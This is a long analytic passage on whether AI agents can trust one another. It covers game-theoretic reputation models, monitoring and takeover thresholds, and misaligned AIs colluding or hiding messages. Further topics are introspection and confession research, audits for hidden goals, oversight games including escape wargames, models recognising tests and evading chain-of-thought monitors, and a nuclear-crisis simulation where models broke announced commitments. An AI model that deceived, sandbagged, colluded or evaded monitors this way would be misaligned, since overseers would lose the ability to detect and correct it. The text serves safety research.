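Two peers may both have reputations to protect. Kreps and Wilson also study an attacker that might be committed to attacking no matter what the victim does. Both sides then have a reason to keep fighting, as in a game of chicken.

In a version with continuous time and the payoffs used above, the two reputations are evenly matched when the attacker's probability of being committed is the square root of the victim's. For example, an attacker at 20% matches a victim at 4%. An attacker at 10% has the weaker reputation, so if it is bluffing it often gives up at once, and a fight starts only half the time. The fight can then last for up to 96% of the time available. An ordinary agent on either side gains nothing from the fight on average, because its expected loss from holding out equals its expected gain from the other giving in.

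### One decisive blow

An attack that destroys the victim ends the victim's interest in its reputation. For the victim, every round in which such an attack is possible may be the last, so the required t is b rather than b^n. In the example, the required t rises from 0.001 to 0.5, and it rises further if the attacker gains more from a decisive attack than from a minor one. Players in Kreps and Wilson's model know in advance when the game will end, but an agent capable of a decisive attack can choose when to end it.

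A hundred earlier rounds in which the victim punished minor intrusions would do little to change this, because an ordinary victim would also retaliate while it had a future to protect.

### Good behaviour that lasts as long as it pays

A misaligned agent may cultivate a reputation for kindness in the same way. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies two players who face the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. By Selten's reasoning, players who are known to be selfish attack each other in every round. But suppose a peer thinks there is a 10% chance that the other agent plays *tit for tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the peer's previous action.

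With the earlier payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 3 for a lone attacker, −1 for its victim and 0 each for mutual attack), a selfish agent that attacks a cooperating peer gets 3 but reveals that it is selfish. Both then attack in every later round and get 0. If the agent instead keeps playing tit for tat, its total stays within 4 points of the peer's. The peer can expect about 0.2 per remaining round, less a small fixed amount, just by cooperating until the agent attacks. With enough rounds left, tit for tat is therefore worth more to the agent than the 3 points from attacking.

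Under Kreps and colleagues' formula, the selfish agent is certain to play tit for tat while more than 52 rounds remain, which covers the first 948 rounds of a 1,000-round game. If the peer instead puts the chance of tit for tat at 1%, the agent is certain to play it only while more than 502 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues regard their bounds as loose. In one example, the formula allows attacks in the last ten rounds, but they would expect one only in the last round.

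The peer gets hundreds of rounds of good behaviour even if the agent is misaligned, but it learns nothing about the agent's goals. After 948 peaceful rounds, its estimate is still 10%, because aligned and misaligned agents have behaved identically. The peer also isn't safe from an attack worth much more than 3. With 50 rounds left, continued cooperation is worth at most 100 to the agent, so a misaligned agent gains more by attacking immediately if the attack is worth more than that. With five rounds left, the threshold falls to 10. A peer that relies on reputation should therefore reduce what it exposes to attack as the relationship nears its end.

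Cooperation also depends on what the peer suspects about the agent. If the peer suspects only that the agent enjoys mutual cooperation, and everyone knows that the peer itself is selfish, both attack in every round. The peer will attack in the last round anyway, so the agent has no mutual cooperation to enjoy there, and cooperation again unravels from the last round backwards. Suspecting that the agent plays tit-for-tat has a different effect, because a tit-for-tat player's next action depends on what the peer does now. When each side suspects that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, they can cooperate until near the end, but only if each expects the other to cooperate.

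Cooperation can continue even after the peer discovers that the agent is selfish. If the agent isn't sure that the peer knows, it keeps acting unselfish and the peer pretends to be deceived, since both gain. In an experiment with people, Andreoni and Miller found that the reputation model predicted behaviour well (*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

Uncertainty about when the game ends can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very slight failure of common knowledge about the number of rounds is enough. But this also makes many other outcomes possible, including unequal ones, so the agents still have to settle on one.

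### Policing by other agents

Other agents can still punish an attacker after it has disabled its victim. Proposition 7 in Mohseni's paper shows when sanctions are strong enough to keep misaligned AIs from spreading. The model is about AIs that leave resources to humans, but the calculation also applies to agents that give up resources by helping peers or by not robbing them when they could.

In the model, each variant of an AI grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant gives up a share x and keeps 1 − x. A misaligned variant gives up nothing, but monitors catch it with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources, so it keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants therefore spread when 1 − σq > 1 − x, which is the same as

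σq < x.

With σ = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the expected sanction is 0.4. Misaligned variants then die out if aligned ones give up 0.1 or 0.3, but take over if aligned ones give up 0.5, so aligned agents that give up more need more policing.

Now suppose that the monitors come from the same population and that misaligned monitors report nobody. If a share z of the population is misaligned, detection falls from its initial level q₀ to q₀(1 − z). The two kinds grow equally fast when σq₀(1 − z) = x, which gives the tipping point

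z = 1 − x/(σq₀).

With σ = 0.8, q₀ = 0.5 and x = 0.1, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than 75% of the population and take over if they make up more. With x = 0.3, this tipping point falls to 25%. If half of the population is misaligned, the expected sanction is 0.2, which is enough to protect aligned agents that give up 0.1 but not those that give up 0.3.

This model assumes that monitoring does not reduce payoffs. If it reduced each aligned variant's payoff by another 0.05, the tipping point for x = 0.1 would fall from 75% to 62.5%. The aligned variants could make up some of their losses by helping only one another, but they would first have to know which agents were aligned. Helping everyone equally would not remove their disadvantage, because misaligned agents would receive just as much help.

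A patient impostor could also evade this kind of policing. If it gives up the same share as an aligned agent, monitors have nothing to punish, and it grows just as fast. If such impostors made up 80% of a population and all stopped pretending at once, the remaining monitors would be too few to prevent a takeover, given a tipping point of 75%. Monitoring behavior can therefore make misaligned agents behave well without stopping them from becoming numerous.

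Mohseni advises choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor. Monitors for AI agents could be humans or simple programs, although these outsiders may catch less as the agents become more capable. Experiments can test whether AI agents police one another in practice.

How fast variants spread also matters. Mohseni simulated a transition in which AIs gradually stop needing humans, starting with a population in which 80% of the AIs had an α of at least 0.99. With a fixed mix of variants, humans on average became worse off than they were before AI when the transition was 75% complete. With the fastest selection he tried, this happened at 29%. The figures depend on his assumptions about humans and AIs, but peers have a similar reason to worry when a rival quickly copies and replaces its agents.

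### One powerful AI or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term *polarity problem* for the question of whether one AI or several will shape the future. They also ask which outcome would be safer for humanity. In their thought experiment, each new powerful AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. Humanity faces either a single AI that has defeated all the others and has a 10% chance of being aligned, or a large population of AIs, about 10% of which are aligned.

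Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a large population of AIs. Its aligned members could speak up for humans, and humans might gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. But the AIs could also fight long wars in which humans would be civilian casualties. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that if lasting conflict is likely enough, humanity might do better to risk a single AI.

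The answer also depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to protect others. If each of ten AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%. But if protection requires four of the ten, the chance is only about 1%. In a very large population of such AIs, the aligned share will almost certainly be close to 10%, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether 10% is enough. If all the AIs come from the same flawed training process, they may all be aligned or all be misaligned, in which case having many of them adds little safety.

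Mohseni's results suggest that an aligned minority of 10% would struggle to maintain its share of the population. In the earlier example, the expected sanction is only 0.04 when 90% of agents are misaligned, so misaligned agents keep 0.96, while aligned agents that give up 0.1 keep 0.90. Aligned agents could maintain their share only if they gave up no more than 0.04.

In Proposition 13, Mohseni adds that helping humans is a public good among AIs that care about them. Every AI that cares benefits when another AI helps, so each would rather let others do it. In equilibrium, an AI gives only after every AI that cares more has given all it has. The most caring AIs therefore grow more slowly than the rest. If even one AI with resources is insufficiently aligned, the human share eventually falls to or below the level that would keep humans as well off as they were before AI. Peers that depend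 on the charity of a few well-aligned agents would face the same problem.

A population of peers may also not last long. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first powerful AI tries to disable its rivals as soon as it can. The attack succeeds if preparing it takes less time than the second AI's lag plus the time the second AI needs to prepare a defence. If the second AI is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare a defence, it can survive an attack that takes 30 days to prepare but not one that takes 10. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks may well be quicker to prepare than defences, because an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. The model assumes the AIs seek power, so it doesn't show that an aligned AI with a head start would attack.

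### Would misaligned AIs unite against humans?

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a blog post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), argues that misaligned AIs would conspire against humans even though they have no loyalty to each other. The post disputes some people's hope that humans could play these AIs off against one another, for instance by having one supervise another.

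The post describes several ways superintelligent AIs might do this. They might all arrive at the same methods of reasoning, so that each could predict the others' decisions without communicating. They might hide messages in ordinary text. They might also agree to build a joint successor that gives some weight to each AI's goals, and hand over their resources to it once humans were out of the way.

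The post's main argument, which does not depend on any of this, is that powerful parties exploit weaker ones because they can negotiate with each other faster and more often. In the post's example, a member of a small tribe offers to help one of two rival colonial powers against the other. The two powers meet many times before the next meeting with the tribe. They discover the scheme, and the second power makes the first a better offer.

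However, frequent talks between AIs would not ensure that they kept their promises. Each AI would still need to know whether its allies meant to share the gains, and an AI willing to betray humans might betray its allies too. The post acknowledges in a footnote that each AI could try to sabotage the joint successor to favour its own goals. It expects superintelligent AIs to overcome this, as humans sometimes do with treaties, and suggests that cryptography might help. The successor plan also assumes that each AI can specify its own goals exactly. AIs that could do this, and could prove to one another that they had done it, would have solved the problem of credible alignment between peers.

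AIs that reason alike might need less of this proof. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose an AI believes that its ally has probability s of making the same choice, and treats its own choice as evidence of the ally's. Cooperating is then worth 2s − (1 − s) and attacking is worth 3(1 − s), so the AI should cooperate if s exceeds two-thirds. Many decision theorists reject this way of choosing, because the AI's choice doesn't cause the ally's. An AI that accepts it still needs grounds for believing that s is high.

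Distrust between AIs lowers the value of a plot against humans. Suppose two AIs have a 60% chance of overthrowing humans and have agreed to split a prize of 100 equally. An AI that intends to keep the agreement can expect 30 from taking part if it is certain that the other will keep it too, but only 15 if it thinks the other is 50% likely to break it and take everything. In the second case, it would do better to expose the plot for a reward of 20, provided that humans could make the offer believable.

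A larger plot also has more possible informers. If each member has a 95% chance of staying loyal to the plot, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stay loyal is 60% in a group of ten and only 8% in a group of fifty. But members that share the same training and reasoning may not act independently, so they may all stay loyal.

The allies could limit how much they had to trust each other by dividing the gains in instalments. Betrayal would become more tempting once they had defeated their common enemy.

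A reader of the post objects that colonial powers fought one another constantly, and that some Native American peoples fared better than others partly because of which powers they allied with. The post's author asks in reply how often colonised peoples ended up better off. The reader also compares an alliance of misaligned AIs to the Axis powers, who the reader thinks would have turned on one another if they had won.

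That reader expects partly aligned AIs to form a rival coalition because they would share at least some concern for humanity. This would give the coalition a common aim that its opponents lacked, though a misaligned AI could try to join by claiming to share it.

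## Experiments: whether models' reports about themselves can be checked

An AI that asks to join a coalition of aligned agents may be sincere and still be wrong about its own goals. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts and motives, so a model can give a convincing account of its own motives whether or not the account reflects anything inside it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's report about its inner state to count as genuine. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, and it must have registered the state in some way before describing it. A model that calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language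 models, is right, but it may say so only because it was trained to. It might say "I am aligned" for the same reason.

### What models notice about themselves

To find out whether a report depends on an inner state, researchers can change the state and see if the report changes. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a model's internal activity when it received a question about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activity for other words to get a pattern that stood for dust. Lindsey told the model that researchers might insert a "thought", inserted the pattern in some trials, and asked whether the model noticed one. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the right word and reported the thought before mentioning that word.

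Claude Opus 4.1, one of the top two of the nine Claude models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to notice a thought. The inserted patterns did not lead it to say yes to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it agreeable.

A "yes" from this model is strong evidence of an inserted thought, but a "no" is only weak evidence against one. Suppose researchers insert a thought half the time, and the model says no whenever it fails to identify one. The model gave no false alarms in 100 trials, but its true false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Even at that rate, a yes would be nearly seven times as likely with an inserted thought as without one. A no would lower the probability of an inserted thought only from 50% to about 45%. Similarly, if agents notice their own goals as rarely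 as this model noticed inserted words, an agent's denial that it has a hidden goal should barely change a peer's estimate of whether it has one, even if the peer knows the denial is sincere.

The model also did better when Lindsey told it what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, inserting a pattern raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers hinted at the right word. An agent with a goal it is unaware of has not been told what to look for either.

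Training made a large difference. Models trained only to predict text, the first stage of training, did no better than chance once Lindsey accounted for false alarms. Some versions trained to refuse fewer requests often claimed to notice inserted thoughts when there were none. So a peer that doesn't know how its rival trained an agent can't tell how much to trust the agent's reports about itself.

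In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the pattern for that word into the model's earlier activity, the model said the word was intentional. The model was evidently consulting its earlier state, as an honest report of an intention requires. But the experiment also shows that someone with access to a model's internals can make it claim an intention it never had. A peer would have to rule out that the agent's owner had tampered with it in this way.

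These tests put models in an artificial situation, and Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the same kind of test, but scores whether a model notices an inserted thought separately from whether it can name the thought. Researchers can score these answers because they know what they inserted, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the goals a model acquired in ordinary training.

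Other researchers have tested whether a model's reports about itself can contain information that an outsider couldn't get by observing its behavior. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own answers and a second model to predict the first one's answers from examples. On simple tasks, the first model's predictions were more accurate. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage when they asked models about grammar. A model's answers matched its own probabilities for sentences no better than they matched the probabilities from a very similar model.

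If Song and colleagues' result also holds for goals, a peer with enough records of an agent's behaviour could predict the agent as well as the agent could predict itself, so a self-report would add nothing. If models do have some private knowledge of their goals, their reports could be useful, but the peer would have to trust the most useful part, which draws on that private knowledge.

### Training a model to confess

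A model may also fail to report its own misbehavior even when it is able to. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to report it. After its main answer, the model writes a confession in which it lists the instructions it should have followed and assesses whether it followed them. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and get more reward by admitting it.

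OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour such as cheating, scheming and making things up. On average, the model broke instructions without confessing in 4.4% of all its answers, including those where it behaved well. How often it failed to confess after misbehaving depends on how often it misbehaved. The rate would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of its answers and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to genuine confusion, for instance because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not notice its mistake.

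In another experiment, OpenAI trained both the answers and the confessions with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, yet its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that this happens because admitting a trick is easier than inventing a good lie. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, the trick earns more reward on average in the main answer. In the confession, the model can show how the trick worked, which is easy to check. Honesty earns more reward there as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, even if a lie would fool the judge the rest of the time.

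This reasoning depends on admissions carrying no penalty. But an agent that admitted hostile plans to a peer might provoke a first strike. OpenAI's results do not show whether honesty learned without penalties would persist under that threat.

The closest test that Barak and colleagues report concerns sandbagging. The model reads that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose. Confession training increased admissions in most tests but apparently reduced them in this one. Most of the failures to confess were borderline, because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%. A peer trying to judge an agent's goals mainly needs to know that motive.

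Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer people's questions honestly but not reveal things they never thought to ask about. A peer would have even less control over the questions. OpenAI requests a confession through a system message, a kind of instruction reserved for whoever runs the model, so a rival running its own agent would decide which confessions its peers saw. Those peers also couldn't confirm that the rival had trained the agent to confess honestly.

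### Looking for a goal that the agent does not mention

Auditors can look for a hidden goal without relying on the agent to report it. In the auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known errors in the systems that scored its answers. They asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

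A peer has no more access than the team that failed. That team's failure doesn't prove that querying a model can never be enough, and the AI investigator in *AuditBench* did best with tools that needed only queries. But in both studies, the researchers had planted something to find. A peer doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so if its search turns up nothing, it has to decide what that means.

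Suppose an audit finds 46.9% of hidden goals and never reports a goal that isn't there. That percentage is the investigator's average success rate on one group of models when it had tools for reading their internals. If a peer puts the probability that an agent is aligned at 0.6, a clean audit raises it to 0.74. With the 40.2% success rate that the investigator achieved without those tools, a clean audit raises it to 0.71. Even these modest gains depend on the unrealistic assumption that the audit makes no false reports. The investigator had ten guesses at each planted behaviour, so most of its guesses were necessarily wrong, and a peer that took every wrong guess seriously would suspect every agent it examined.

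Lie detectors like those of Goyal and colleagues also work best with access to a model's internals, and they need examples of lies for training. Researchers can easily collect false statements about geography or arithmetic because they know the right answers. To collect false statements about a model's goals, they have to plant the goals themselves, and a detector trained on planted goals may not work on others.

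### How detection depends on the gap in ability

The outcome depends on how capable the two sides are, as well as on access. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having 15 language models compete in four games of deception and detection, playing both the deceiver, called Houdini, and the overseer, called Guard. The study mostly concerns weak AIs overseeing stronger ones, but its method also covers agents of equal strength.

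| Game | Houdini's task | Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Secretly eliminate villagers without being voted out | Identify the killer and vote it out | Both improve, Guards faster |
| Debate | Argue for one of two opposing answers | Judge which answer is right | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a working program | Detect the fault by reading the program | Both improve, Houdinis faster |
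| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Keep the AI contained | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change |

In Mafia, the players talk each day and vote on whom to remove, and the killer wins once only one of the five villagers is left. In Debate, two models argue for three rounds, and then a third picks the winner without seeing the text that the question is about. In Wargames, each side submits five actions for each of five simulated months, and another model decides what happens and whether the AI has escaped.

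**The rating method.** Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. In each game, each model has one rating as Guard and one as Houdini, chosen to fit the results as closely as possible. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. They acknowledge that a model may score well there because people like its style.

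They expected skill at a game to go through three phases as general ability rises: very weak models cannot play, better models improve steadily, and the best have nothing left to learn. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying the next one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by ending its turns on 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, so once it knows this, the second player's ability makes no difference. If hiding a goal and detecting one resemble this game, the outcome between two very capable peers would depend on which side the situation favours, and becoming more capable would not help the loser.

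Two agents with the same general ability may therefore have very unequal chances of winning. In one hypothetical setting from Engels and colleagues, the Houdini's game rating is 200 points below that of an equally capable Guard, so the Guard wins 76% of the time. In another, the Houdini's rating is 400 points above the Guard's, and the Guard wins only 9% of the time.

In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than 50% of their games against the weakest Guards, so a Guard had the advantage over a Houdini of equal strength. But many Houdinis lost because they could not write a working backdoor. More capable models wrote more working backdoors, though these were no better at fooling a given Guard. Part of the Guards' advantage therefore came from Houdinis' programming failures, and that part will disappear as models become better programmers.

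When two peers become more capable together, the one whose game rating rises faster with general ability gains the advantage. Suppose a Guard gains half a point of game rating for each point of general ability, while a Houdini gains a fifth of a point. If two evenly matched agents each gain 400 points of general ability, the Guard's chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%. If the two rates are reversed, it falls to 33%. In Engels and colleagues' fitted lines, equal gains in general ability favour the Guard in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, the Guard's lead shrinks as both agents gain ability and eventually becomes a disadvantage.

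The result for Debate depends on the questions. On a set that tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful. On a set of yes-or-no questions, greater ability made little difference for judges or debaters. The game also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues note that advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge.

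In the setting where a Guard wins 76% of the time against a Houdini of equal general ability, both sides gain one point of game rating for each point of general ability. If the Houdini has 500 more points of general ability, the Guard's chance of winning falls to 15%.

This changes how much a peer can learn from watching another agent. Suppose the peer puts the probability that the agent is aligned at 0.6, and wrongly suspects 5% of aligned agents. If it catches 76% of deceivers, finding nothing suspicious should raise its estimate to 0.86. If it catches only 15%, the estimate should rise to just 0.63. If it catches 76% of deceivers but also suspects 40% of aligned agents, the estimate should rise only to 0.79. Backdoor Code does not penalize a Guard for suspecting honest code, so a Guard's win rate there is weak evidence of how useful its judgements would be to a peer.

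A weak overseer can also work through intermediaries, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. The overseer vets a slightly stronger AI, which then vets a stronger one, and so on up to the target. If the Guard in the example covers the 500-point gap in two equal steps, it has a 43% chance at each step and an 18% chance of succeeding at both, compared with 15% for a single step and 16% for three steps. If Houdinis have the advantage at equal strength, intermediaries lower the chance of success, because each step adds a contest that the Guard will probably lose.

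Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed about 51% of the time in Debate and 10% in Wargames if the Houdini had 400 more points of general ability than the Guard. They assume that the overseer uses the best number of steps and that skill keeps rising along the fitted lines. These figures are extrapolations, because the models they list span only about 270 points of general ability. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not follow the same lines.

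Peers have a smaller gap to overcome, but they need to succeed every time. Engels and colleagues point out that even a small failure rate adds up over repeated checks. If a peer has a 1% chance of missing something disastrous at each check, and the checks are independent, it will more likely than not have missed something after 69 checks.

The Guards in Mafia and Debate saw only what the other players wrote, which is what a peer might see. A peer may have less information than the Guards in Backdoor Code, since a rival might not show it any code. The Guard in Wargames had powers that a peer lacks, such as ordering audits and restricting the AI's changes to itself. In all four games, researchers instructed the models to deceive. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the results may therefore understate what a model trained to deceive could do.

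**Evidence that monitors overlook.** Greater ability may not be what an overseer most needs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) compares the accuracy of nine language models acting as safety monitors with the best accuracy the evidence allows. It varies how much the evidence from two cases differs, from 0, where both always produce the same evidence, to 1, where they never do. If the two cases are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 50% at 0 and 100% at 1.

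When the cases were indistinguishable, the models performed at about chance, as any monitor must. When the cases were fully distinguishable, the models scored 39 points below the optimum on average, although a 20-line program reached it. The shortfall ranged from 30 to 49 points and showed no clear relation to the models' general ability. With nine models, the study could have detected only a strong relation.

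When researchers gave seven of the models a procedure for comparing the evidence, their average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, so most of their difficulty had come from not knowing what to compare. *The Oversight Gap* does not explain the remaining shortfall of about 16 points, which may reflect a lack of ability. Two peers could both miss evidence that a simple checklist would reveal, and sharing a checklist is much easier than sharing weights. But to write a checklist for judging goals, someone would have to know which behaviour distinguishes an aligned agent from a misaligned one.

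### Models that recognise a test

Audits and monitoring both rely on an agent behaving the same way when observed as it would elsewhere. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported a method for training models not to act covertly. Across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also remarked more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered a model's written reasoning, it acted covertly less often if the change made it more aware of being tested, and more often if the change made it less aware.

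In one experimental run, the share of cases in which the model reasoned about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share in which it recognised a test may be higher, because a model can recognise one without writing that down. Suppose an agent acts covertly in 5% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, testers will see covert actions in about 4% of all tests. If it recognises 90%, they will see covert actions in only 0.5%, the same rate as for an agent that recognises no tests and acts covertly 0.5% of the time.

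A fall from 13% to 0.4% can therefore reflect better goals, better recognition of tests or both. The experiments that changed the model's awareness show that recognition accounts for some of the fall, but they don't show how much. They also required editing the model's reasoning, which a peer can't do to a rival's agent.

One advantage a peer has over a tester is that it deals with the agent in real business, where there is no test for the agent to recognise. But the agent usually knows the peer is watching, so a patient misaligned agent may still behave well.

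### Reasoning that is becoming harder to read

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read it, or have other models read it, for signs of misbehaviour. This can reveal an intention that the model's actions do not show, such as a plan to fail a test on purpose.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests undetected, and it sometimes evaded monitors in certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning in seemingly unrelated text, so the risk may largely be limited to tasks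 that need little reasoning.

Astra's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than for Sol across most output lengths. According to the documentation quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, OpenAI tested Astra both with and without incentives to evade monitoring. Most of the evasion findings come from the tests with incentives, so they show how well Astra can evade monitoring when told to, but not how often it would choose to.

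OpenAI also calls Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. Fewer flags could mean that the model misbehaves less, that monitors notice less of what it does, or both. For example, if Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and monitors noticed 80% of the cases, it would receive 80 flags. Astra would receive 40 if it misbehaved in 50 tasks and monitors still noticed 80%, or if it misbehaved in 100 and they noticed 40%. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the view that Astra misbehaves less, though a model that recognises tests could distort those results too. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

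Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of the reasoning of those companies' models. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow.

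A peer rarely sees a rival's chain of thought, so it loses little directly when that text becomes less informative. It loses more if it relies on assurances from the rival's developer, which depend partly on what the developer can read. Confessions might replace some of the lost information. Barak and colleagues report that confessions work even when a model answers without a chain of thought. In many of their comparisons, however, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought.

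Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo responded to the news by urging OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. If outside inspectors could confirm that a developer followed such a standard, a peer of the developer's AI would at least know that someone could read that AI's reasoning, even though the standard would not let the peer read it.

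## Experiments and incidents: AI agents that bluff, threaten and police one another

A peer that cannot read another agent's reasoning can still compare what the agent says with what it then does. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, made this comparison for the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google), which played rival leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. No model had authority over its rival or could see the rival's reasoning, so each was in much the same position as such a peer.

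### A simulated nuclear crisis

Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One fictional state had more nuclear weapons, and the other had larger conventional forces. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next action, announced its own and then chose one, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored each action from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the models the scores.

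Both sides acted at the same time and saw each other's announcements and actions only afterwards, so a false announcement could not mislead the rival in the same turn. It could only change the model's record, where the rival could see the last five turns and, for longer, any dramatic breach.

Payne counted an announcement as matching the action if the two lay within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Action matched | Action went further | Action fell short |
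|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The 50-point margin overstates how often the models kept their word at the low end of the scale. A model that announced a formal protest (3 points) and then sent troops across the border (50 points) counts as having kept its word. Higher up, most neighbouring actions are at least 75 points apart, so going one step further than announced usually counts as a mismatch.

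Claude's announcements matched 84% of its actions below 200 points, but only 27% of those between 200 and 500 and 40% of those above 500. In nearly all the mismatches above 200 points, Claude did more than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

Some of this pattern would appear without any strategy, because the figures group turns by the action Claude took. Suppose an agent picks its announcement and its action independently at random, with low, medium and high equally likely for each. Two-thirds of its high actions would exceed the announcement, and none of its low actions would. Its medium actions would exceed the announcement as often as they fell short of it, but Claude's exceeded it 70% of the time and fell short 3% of the time. So Claude probably did understate its escalations, though it is harder to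 tell whether it built trust on purpose. Either way, its average of 72% would mislead a peer, which needs to know how often an agent keeps its word when breaking it would do the most damage.

The models issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Rivals de-escalated in the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, so the figure mostly describes how rivals responded to a model that often failed to follow through. We also can't tell whether the threats had any effect without knowing how often rivals de-escalated after turns with no threat.

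Nuclear actions were no better at getting rivals to de-escalate. Rivals de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which includes announcements and threats as well as strikes. For actions at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, Payne gives a rate of 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 31%.

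**Credibility.** Payne also concludes that high credibility on both sides accelerated conflict instead of preventing it. The evidence comes from the three games in which a model played itself. Two copies of Claude, both with high credibility, turned to nuclear options in turn 4, and their game ended in turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2, also with high credibility, turned to them in turn 6 but played all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Two copies of Gemini, both with low credibility, turned to nuclear options in turn 1, and their game ended in turn 9.

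The least credible pair was therefore the first to turn to nuclear options, and one of the two credible pairs barely escalated. Only one game supports the conclusion. The three games also used different scenarios, so their differences may have nothing to do with credibility. Zagare's argument that a credible threat is not enough for deterrence is a better reason to doubt that credibility brings peace.

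In each turn, the side that took the higher-scoring action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a small nuclear strike made later threats more valuable. The scenario descriptions also encouraged escalation. In one, the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and in another, backing down would lose the players their allies.

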